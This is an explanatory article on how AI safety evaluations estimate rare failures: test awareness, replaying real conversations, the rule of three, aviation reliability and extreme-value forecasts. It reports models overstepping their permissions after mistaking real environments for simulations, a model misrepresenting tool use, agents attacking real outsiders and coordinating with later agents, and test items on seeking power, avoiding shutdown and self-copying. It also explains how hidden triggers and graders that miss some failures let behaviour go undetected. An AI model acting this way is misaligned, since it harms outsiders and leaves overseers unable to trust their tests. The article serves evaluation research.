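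Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, such as a message denying access to a file, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. Their behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. When they guessed its purpose correctly, they respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, the figure was only 22.8%, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases and real sessions matched only roughly, but the result shows that models do not always behave worse in use than in tests.

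Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test or in real use. In OpenAI's system card, AISI observes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then exceeded their permissions. A model that behaves recklessly only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it makes that mistake in real use.

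### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The model that OpenAI is about to release then writes a new reply in place of the old model's. Another model grades the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. An automated audit also looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

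If GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 20 out of 100,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is that it will misbehave at the same rate after release. OpenAI can check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

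The replays seem to have largely avoided the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It also reasoned about grading or oversight in 0.08% of replays and 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% of runs on tests for scheming. This is unsurprising, since most of the text in a replay is real.

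### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast between about 6.7 and 15 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

A developer may care more about whether a problem is about to get worse. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts in seven. The prompts were a little unlucky, because three of their six misses were on extremism, where they produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

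The simulation did less well against an even simpler method, assuming the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. Many of the rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change was often a good guess. The simulation did better on large changes, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

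Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Later they found two mistakes in the methods they were comparing it with, and correcting them reduced the simulation's advantage. They say that its remaining advantage over the Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

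The simulation's most interesting success and its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 involve the same behaviour. GPT-5.1 had picked up a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They found that their audit would have caught it before release. But it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer habit. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, and the true rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

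The same graders score the replays and the real conversations, so if they overlook some form of deception in both, this comparison will make the forecast look more accurate than it is. For several kinds of deception, the graders rely on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private conversations. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but WildChat also comes from ChatGPT users, so it may be a worse guide to other companies' models.

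### Old conversations and new habits

In a replay, the new model continues a conversation that an older model helped to write. To measure the effect of this, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Using GPT-5.2's conversations caused less error than differences between the replay software and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

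This is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and people used them in similar ways. Simulating only one reply is also a limitation. A chatbot might make someone dependent on it over forty messages, each slightly warmer than the last, but a replay that begins at message forty would keep the older model's first thirty-nine replies. The simulation did underestimate how often GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance, forecasting a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 when the true rate was 32.1. Williams and colleagues don't establish that simulating a single reply caused this error, and their early attempts to simulate several replies brought no meaningful improvement.

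Users also change what they ask for. If a new model can book flights, nobody will have asked the old one to do it, so replaying old conversations won't show what happens when the new model books the wrong flight. More recent conversations would probably give better forecasts, but they can't include requests people haven't thought of yet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method works when there is a sudden jump in what a model can do.

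### Long tasks with real tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used last month have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a judge, also a language model, pairs of real and simulated sessions from OpenAI staff and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated session as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

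OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks was less convincing with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. A different judge picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions.

That seems too little to reverse the comparison between the two models, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Even if Astra behaved perfectly whenever its reasoning showed awareness, the earlier formula would raise its count to no more than about 38. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Neither calculation accounts for awareness that didn't show in the reasoning.

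### Failures too rare to appear

Deployment simulation can find only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. If a model fails catastrophically in one conversation in ten million, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, a failure at that rate would happen about 13,000 times a day.

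## What a run of tests without a failure shows

Suppose a test matches real use perfectly, and a model completes 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without a failure. The model may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that 3,000 conversations were too few to include a failure. A short calculation shows how high its failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, evaluators reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of

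(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a system fails less than once in N uses takes about 3N tests without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 such tests, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000, and a model that receives a million queries a day could fail 1,000 times a day. To show that ChatGPT would fail less than once a day at its June 2025 volume, OpenAI would have needed about 7.9 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days' worth of messages.

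After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same bound therefore takes about one and a half times as many tests, whereas showing a rate ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

The bound applies only to the average failure rate over the contexts that the trials came from, and that average can be low even if the system fails every time in a rare context. A system could therefore have a hidden trigger that almost nobody types and still pass every test in a run of any practical length.

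The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that 95% of the models that pass are below the bound. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate versions, all of which fail once in 1,000 answers on average. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. If the developer releases that version and reports only its result, the clean run is mostly due to luck.

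### How much depends on prior belief

People usually want to know how likely it is that the tested model is safe enough. Calculating this requires Bayes' theorem and a prior, which is how probable the evaluator thought each failure rate was before the test.

Suppose an evaluator is sure that a model fails either once in a million answers or once in 1,000. At the lower rate, it would get through 3,000 trials without a failure 99.7% of the time, and at the higher rate, 5% of the time. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 20. If the higher rate were one in 100,000 instead, the model would almost always pass at either rate, so a clean run would hardly change the odds.

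| Belief in "one in a million" before the test | After 3,000 clean trials, if the alternative is one in 1,000 | After 3,000 clean trials, if the alternative is one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 1.03% |
| 50% | 95% | 50.7% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 90.2% |

Real evaluators have to consider a whole range of rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, began with an observer who knows nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, this observer's probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

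t₀ / (t₀ + t)

There is therefore a 50% chance of another clean run as long as the last one. Counting trials instead of hours, a model with 3,000 clean trials has an even chance of passing the next 3,000 but only a 0.3% chance of passing the next million. For this observer, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 3/n after n clean trials is about 5%, so the way people tend to read the rule of three is correct here.

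Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to expect their work to be good. They then ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already give it a 45.8% chance before the test, so the test adds only 4.2 percentage points.

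A good track record might justify a strong prior belief, but only if it is long. If all n of a company's earlier products met the standard, and the observer began with no opinion about the company, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe models in a row, the ninth would have a 90% chance of being safe. This assumes that the ninth is similar to the first eight, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Successive AI models differ in what they can do, so the assumption is even harder to defend for them.

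### Aircraft software

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this standard would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. That is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

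Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

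A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only with another long clean run. This is a problem for AI developers, who often respond to a failure by training the model further. Retraining changes the model's weights, so the earlier clean trials were run on a different set of weights from the one now being judged.

Aviation regulators responded by giving up on numerical failure rates for software. They stated in their guidelines that no available method gave enough confidence in an estimated rate, and told manufacturers to follow good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. British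 nuclear regulators instead advised in the early 1990s never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate safety mechanisms.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers had used their earlier argument to defend the aviation guidelines, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate, regulators are right not to ask for it. Others thought that probabilities tempted people to delude themselves, and wanted stricter engineering practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between sets of practices means asking which of them makes accidents less likely, which is a question about probability. They also note that careful engineering is mainly evidence that a program has no faults at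 all, not that it fails less often than some stated rate. Such evidence is more useful for a short program that might be perfect than for a language model, which draws its answers at random and gives a great many bad ones some small probability.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same bound to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then without a death, but by the rule of three its death rate could still have been as high as about 210 times the human rate.

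Estimating a failure rate takes longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate the rate to within a fraction δ at 95% confidence, testers need to see about (1.96/δ)² failures. If the failures are deaths, a 20% margin requires 96 of them. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

In reply, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes, which will be more common than deaths because driverless cars will keep the seat belts and air bags that prevent most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, answered that this holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Instead of waiting for a disaster, an AI evaluator could similarly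 count the times a model oversteps its permissions, but would need some idea of how often this leads to disaster.

Another critic, Derek Jones, called the 400-year figure silly. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND report was about whether to allow cars onto the roads in large numbers, and a fleet of 100,000 means they have already been allowed. Similarly, a chatbot's first three days of public use may provide billions of trials, but the public bears the consequences of any failures among them.

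AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many tests at once and faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found that this makes a big difference for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one with a single input a month needs 16 days. A large company can easily test three million short chat replies, but the same number of week-long tasks for a coding agent would take more than 57,000 years of running time, though that time could be spread over many machines.

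### Ten thousand answers from a hundred contexts

The rule of three assumes that the trials come from the deployment distribution, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. It also assumes that the trials are independent, and they may not be even if their contexts are perfectly realistic.

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 contexts at random from real use, samples 100 answers in each, and sees no failures. With n = 10,000, the bound would be 0.03%. But the evaluator has looked at only 100 contexts. For k contexts with m answers each,

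P(no failures) = [average of (1 − Q(c))^m]^k

where the average is over the deployment distribution. If the failure probability Q(c) is the same everywhere, this is (1 − p)^(km), and the bound is 3/(km), or 0.03%. If some contexts always fail and the rest never do, the repeated answers add nothing. The formula becomes (1 − p)^k, and the bound is 3/k, or 3%, which is a hundred times as high.

Every other pattern falls between these two. Since (1 − Q)^m is never larger than 1 − Q, the chance of a clean run can't exceed (1 − A)^k, where A is the overall failure rate. The 3% bound therefore holds however the failures are distributed. The 0.03% bound needs evidence that failures are spread evenly, which a clean run can't provide because it contains no failures.

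The same problem arises when evaluators make a large test out of a small one. A set of 10,000 prompts may consist of 100 templates with different names and numbers filled in. Such variations are better than exact repeats, because small changes of wording can greatly change a model's failure probability. But if a model fails on a subject that no template mentions, more names and numbers won't reveal it. A cautious evaluator would divide three by the 100 templates rather than the 10,000 prompts.

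### When the grader makes mistakes

Computers are now fast enough to run very large numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini observe that this shifts the doubt to other things, including whether the procedure that checks the answers can be trusted.

Suppose one answer in a million is a real failure, and the grader also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Among a million answers, the evaluator should expect one real failure and about 100 false alarms. Subtracting 100 from the total doesn't reveal the real failure, because the number of false alarms will vary by about ten from one test to the next by chance. A model that never failed would get almost the same number of flags, and neither model would have a realistic chance of finishing the test with none.

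People can check the flagged answers. Reading a hundred of them is a day's work or so, provided that the reader can recognise a failure. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because nobody is going to reread the other 999,900 answers. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, a run with no flags shows only that p × s is below 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(s × n)

If 3,000 trials produce no recorded failures, using a grader that catches 80% of failures instead of all of them raises the upper bound on the failure rate only slightly, from one in 1,000 to one in 800. But a grader may catch nearly all failures of one kind and none of another, as when it marks a model's lies as true. No number of tests can put a bound on the rate of failures that the grader never catches.

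Evaluators can estimate s by planting failures among the answers. If the grader catches all of 300 planted failures, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of failures like those. This test doesn't measure how well the grader catches kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

### Ten runs out of 122

Tests often do find failures, which give a lower bound as well as an upper one. For example, AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven AI models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm.

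Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%, calculated from the binomial distribution. Ten or more such runs would occur only 2.5% of the time if the failure rate were 4.0%, as would ten or fewer if it were 14.6%.

That interval combines all seven models, and their individual results differ. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had incidents in nine of its 43 runs, a rate of 21% with an interval from 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 runs, with an interval from about 0.1% to 15%. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined, but by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine runs without an incident are compatible with a rate as high as 28%.

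The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the incidents to a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. If that agent had behaved differently, several of the later runs might have had no incidents, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest, by an amount that can't be calculated from the counts alone.

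Even a correct interval would apply only to further runs of the same kind, with the same mixture of models. These agents had a difficult hacking task and open access to the internet, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Nobody had told them not to target outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and the 8.2% does not estimate the share of Mythos 5's customers who should expect an attack.

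AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, which is a good reason not to conclude much from the 44 runs without a failure.

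## Forecasting the worst cases from a small sample

Two models can both give a harmless answer in a test even if one had a one-in-100 chance of failing and the other a one-in-a-trillion chance. Counting both as passes hides how much closer the first came to failing. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to use these near misses. They measure the failure probability in every test context, see how fast the highest probabilities rise as the test gets bigger, and extend that trend to a deployment too large to test. Anthropic compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

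### From near misses to a forecast

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 contexts at random from the ones a model will meet. The evaluator first measures the failure probability p of each context, for example by sampling many answers, and converts it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher failure probability gives a higher score. For example, 0.0001 becomes about −2.2, 0.01 becomes −1.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.4. The score has no upper limit, so the evaluator can extend a line through the scores as far as necessary, and every point on it will still convert back to a probability below 1.

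The evaluator then ranks the contexts. About one context in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, about two in 1,000 score as high as the second, and so on. Using only the ten highest scores, the evaluator fits a straight line by least squares:

ln(share of contexts that score this high) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. In a deployment with n contexts, the worst should be roughly the one-in-n context, so the evaluator sets the share to 1/n. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n,

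−ln n = a × score + b

score = −(ln n + b) / a

Finally, p = exp(−exp(−score)) turns the score back into a probability.

According to this formula, every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score, which multiplies −ln p by the same factor. The logarithm of the worst failure probability therefore follows a power law in n, so two points are enough for a rough forecast, instead of ten. Suppose the worst of 100 contexts has a failure probability of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.01. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has halved from 4 to 2, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase in n.

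| Number of contexts | −log p of the worst context | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.32 (forecast) |

The formula for the score in Anthropic's paper mistakenly has a minus sign before b. With the minus sign, the result in this example would be 99.8% at 10,000 contexts instead of 10%.

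The forecast depends heavily on a few contexts. If the failure probability of the worst of the 1,000 had been 0.003 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.1 instead of 0.32.

### What the line can predict

Anthropic calls the highest failure probability among n contexts the worst-query risk. In the example, it is 0.32 for 100,000 contexts. Even an evaluator who knew the line perfectly couldn't predict this value exactly, because it depends on which contexts turn up. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the worst of n contexts exceeds the one-in-n level about 63% of the time, so the forecast is not an upper bound.

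The behaviour frequency is the share of contexts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. If the evaluator only cares about contexts where the model fails more than half the time, the line in the example gives an estimate of about one in 540,000 contexts.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n contexts once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

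If the example's line held over the whole range, the model would fail in about 5.7 of every 100,000 answers. An evaluator who sampled one answer in each of 1,000 contexts would have about a 94% chance of seeing no failures. Over 100,000 contexts, the chance of at least one failure would be 99.7%. By the rule of three, an evaluator who saw no failures in 1,000 answers could conclude only that there should be fewer than 300 in 100,000. The forecast of about six is much more precise, but it depends on the line being right.

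Most of those six failures would come from contexts with failure probabilities well below the highest. The worst context would contribute only about a third of a failure on average. In Anthropic's experiments, too, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single context had a high failure probability.

### Why the scores might follow a line

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A well-known theorem holds that the average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for the largest draw. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution tends towards one of three shapes after suitable rescaling. Two of them describe quantities with very heavy tails and quantities with a ceiling. The third is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the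 largest value is at most x is

exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location and β the spread. The chance of exceeding x is one minus this expression. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is tiny. The chance of exceeding x is therefore about exp(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is about −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x with slope −1/β.

Anthropic expects the Gumbel shape by analogy with training. A language model's error on new text falls along a power law as developers train it with more computing power. Trying more contexts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p may fall in the same way. The researchers offer this as intuition and rely on their experiments to show that the line works.

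Even if the largest score follows a Gumbel distribution, the line may not be straight over the range that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum give the bell curve as an example. The largest of many draws from it tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the share of draws above a value keeps bending downwards as the value rises. About one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average, and one in 10,000 lies above 3.72. A line through these two points puts the one-in-a-million value at 4.98, but the true value is 4.75. This error grows as the line is extended further.

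### Requests for dangerous knowledge

Anthropic first tested the method on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each, designed to get the answer out of another model. The researchers discarded any prompt that already contained a key part of the answer.

Measuring tiny failure probabilities by sampling would have taken too long, so in most of the experiments the researchers calculated the probability that the model would reply with one particular sentence that revealed the answer. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other reply that would give the same information.

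They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. That method was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

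The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error implies that the other 28% were off by at least three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors matter little in practice because the probabilities were extremely small. Anthropic plots them on a scale that goes down to 10^−40, and the difference between one failure in 10^30 answers and one in 10^33 has no practical importance. The average difference between the forecast and the true probability was less than 0.02.

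For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The straight line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the bell curve 72%. When the test grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, the straight line's typical error also fell from a factor of about 100 to about 20, while the bell curve's error hardly improved.

The gap between the two methods was wider for behaviour frequency. The researchers measured the probability of a key word in the telltale sentence, given the words before it, and made forecasts only when very few or no test prompts had crossed the threshold. The straight line was off by a factor of about six and the bell curve by a factor of about 4,500. A method that slightly underestimates how high the scores go can greatly underestimate how many contexts cross a given level. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test prompts and deployments of up to 500,000, the straight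 line was off by a factor of about 20 and the bell curve by a factor of about 300.

Another experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test prompt worked more than half the time but some later prompt did.

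These errors are smaller partly because the problem was easier. With 500 answers per prompt, the lowest nonzero failure rate the researchers could observe was one in 500, so the probabilities covered a much narrower range. The largest deployment also had only 10,000 prompts. A separate limitation is that an answer can contain the right word without giving usable instructions.

Anthropic also used the forecasts to plan attacks on a model. For the same cost, an evaluator could have a cheap model write many prompts or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. Choosing by forecast identified the more successful option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two options' worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100.

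### A hundred thousand system prompts

A model can also misbehave when nobody is trying to make it do so. To study this, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales, medicine and law, with 15 different tones. The researchers gave the model 107 multiple-choice questions under these system prompts. Each question offered a choice between an acceptable action and one in which the assistant would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. In one, a government agency wants help with its decisions, and the assistant can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies, which counts as seeking power.

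The failure probability of a system prompt was the probability that the model chose the bad option. The method forecast the highest such probability with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But many of these cases were easy because some system prompt in the test set had already led the model to prefer the bad option. Where none had, the average error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the bell curve. When the researchers averaged or otherwise combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

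The forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model prefer the bad option were off by a factor of about 11, compared with about 12,500 for the bell curve. Such forecasts are useful to a company whose customers write their own system prompts, because the company can't test every prompt.

The researchers warn that they used a small set of artificial questions, and that a model's choice between two options may not reflect what it does when it can write freely. Some of the bad options are fairly mild. An assistant that would rather draft new policies than analyse old ones may only find the first task more interesting to describe, so that preference is not a reason to expect it to seize power.

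### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

If the scores really followed a straight line, one might expect the forecast to be too high about as often as it was too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show that it is usually too high. They break the error down as follows:

forecast score − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term arises because the ten scores never fall exactly at the values expected for their ranks. This scatter tends to make the fitted line too shallow, so it reaches a share of 1/n at too high a score. The average size of this error, relative to how fast the worst score rises with n, depends only on how many scores the evaluator uses and how much bigger the deployment is than the test. With ten scores, it is 0.79 for a deployment 10 times as big as the test, 1.53 for 100 times and 2.26 for 1,000 times. A million simulated trials for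 each of several deployment sizes confirmed these predictions.

If the line in the earlier example were exactly right, the worst of 100,000 contexts would typically have a failure probability of about 0.38, but a forecast from 1,000 contexts would typically be about 0.54. That error is sizeable, though on the cautious side. It fits Anthropic's results, in which fewer than half of the straight-line forecasts were too low and overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

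The curvature term can raise or lower the forecast, depending on how the line bends. If the worst score rises more and more slowly as n grows, as with the bell curve, curvature makes the forecast even higher than the rank term does alone. If the worst score rises faster and faster, curvature lowers the forecast, perhaps too far. An evaluator can't reliably tell from ten points which will happen, because the bend may begin beyond the last of them.

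### A kind of failure that the test never meets

The occupancy term is the dangerous one. Suppose one context in 10,000 contains a hidden trigger that makes the model fail every time, and the evaluator tests 1,000 contexts before a deployment of 100,000. If the trigger contexts make up a share ε of use, with M contexts in the test and N in the deployment, the chance that the test misses them all but the deployment includes at least one is about

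e^(−Mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

Here that chance is about 90%. When this happens, the ten highest scores in the test all come from ordinary contexts, and the line forecasts only how bad ordinary contexts will get. It might predict a worst failure probability of one in a million, even though about ten contexts in deployment will certainly make the model fail.

No correction based on the forecast alone can fix this, because two models with identical scores on the 1,000 test contexts would get identical forecasts even if only one had the trigger. The method can find a failure that is unlikely in many contexts and more likely in a few. It does much worse with a brittle model, which fails in a few contexts and shows no sign of the problem in the others.

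A larger test helps if it includes several of the rare contexts. A larger test that includes fewer can make the forecast erratic, because a single trigger context among the ten highest scores may tilt the line.

### The tail in real conversations

To see what tails look like in real data, Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They scored the opening messages of English conversations on several measures, including the length of the reply, a toxicity rating, how improbable the reply's words were under a small language model, and the probability that this model would begin its own reply with one of 38 offensive words. They then used samples of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000.

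If the rank term were the only source of error, every measure would have had an average error of 0.79 in the units above. The average error was 2.46 for toxicity, 1.85 for length, 0.83 for average surprise per token and 0.35 for offensive openings. For the total surprise of a whole reply, it was −0.66, so those forecasts were too low on average.

Schwarzer and Niekum think that several of the scores have a ceiling. The worst of 50,000 conversations comes close to it, but the top ten of 5,000 do not, so the fitted line keeps rising after the real scores level off. Larger samples did not generally remove the problem, and neither did fitting the line to more points. Using 500 scores instead of ten changed the error for length from positive to −1.51 and raised the error for surprise per token to 6.65.

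These measures are only loosely related to dangerous behaviour, and the language model was tiny by current standards. But the results cast doubt on using a standard correction. An evaluator who used reply lengths to work out how much to adjust the forecast would get the adjustment wrong for toxicity.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model so that its failures follow the line. They split a collection of contexts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst cases in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. They make a new random split at every training step so that the model can't memorise which contexts belong to which set.

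Training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one illustrative run, a model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast chance of a leak on the worst prompt was 35%, when the true figure was 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the true figure was 98.3%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any contribution to the training that would raise the risk of a context.

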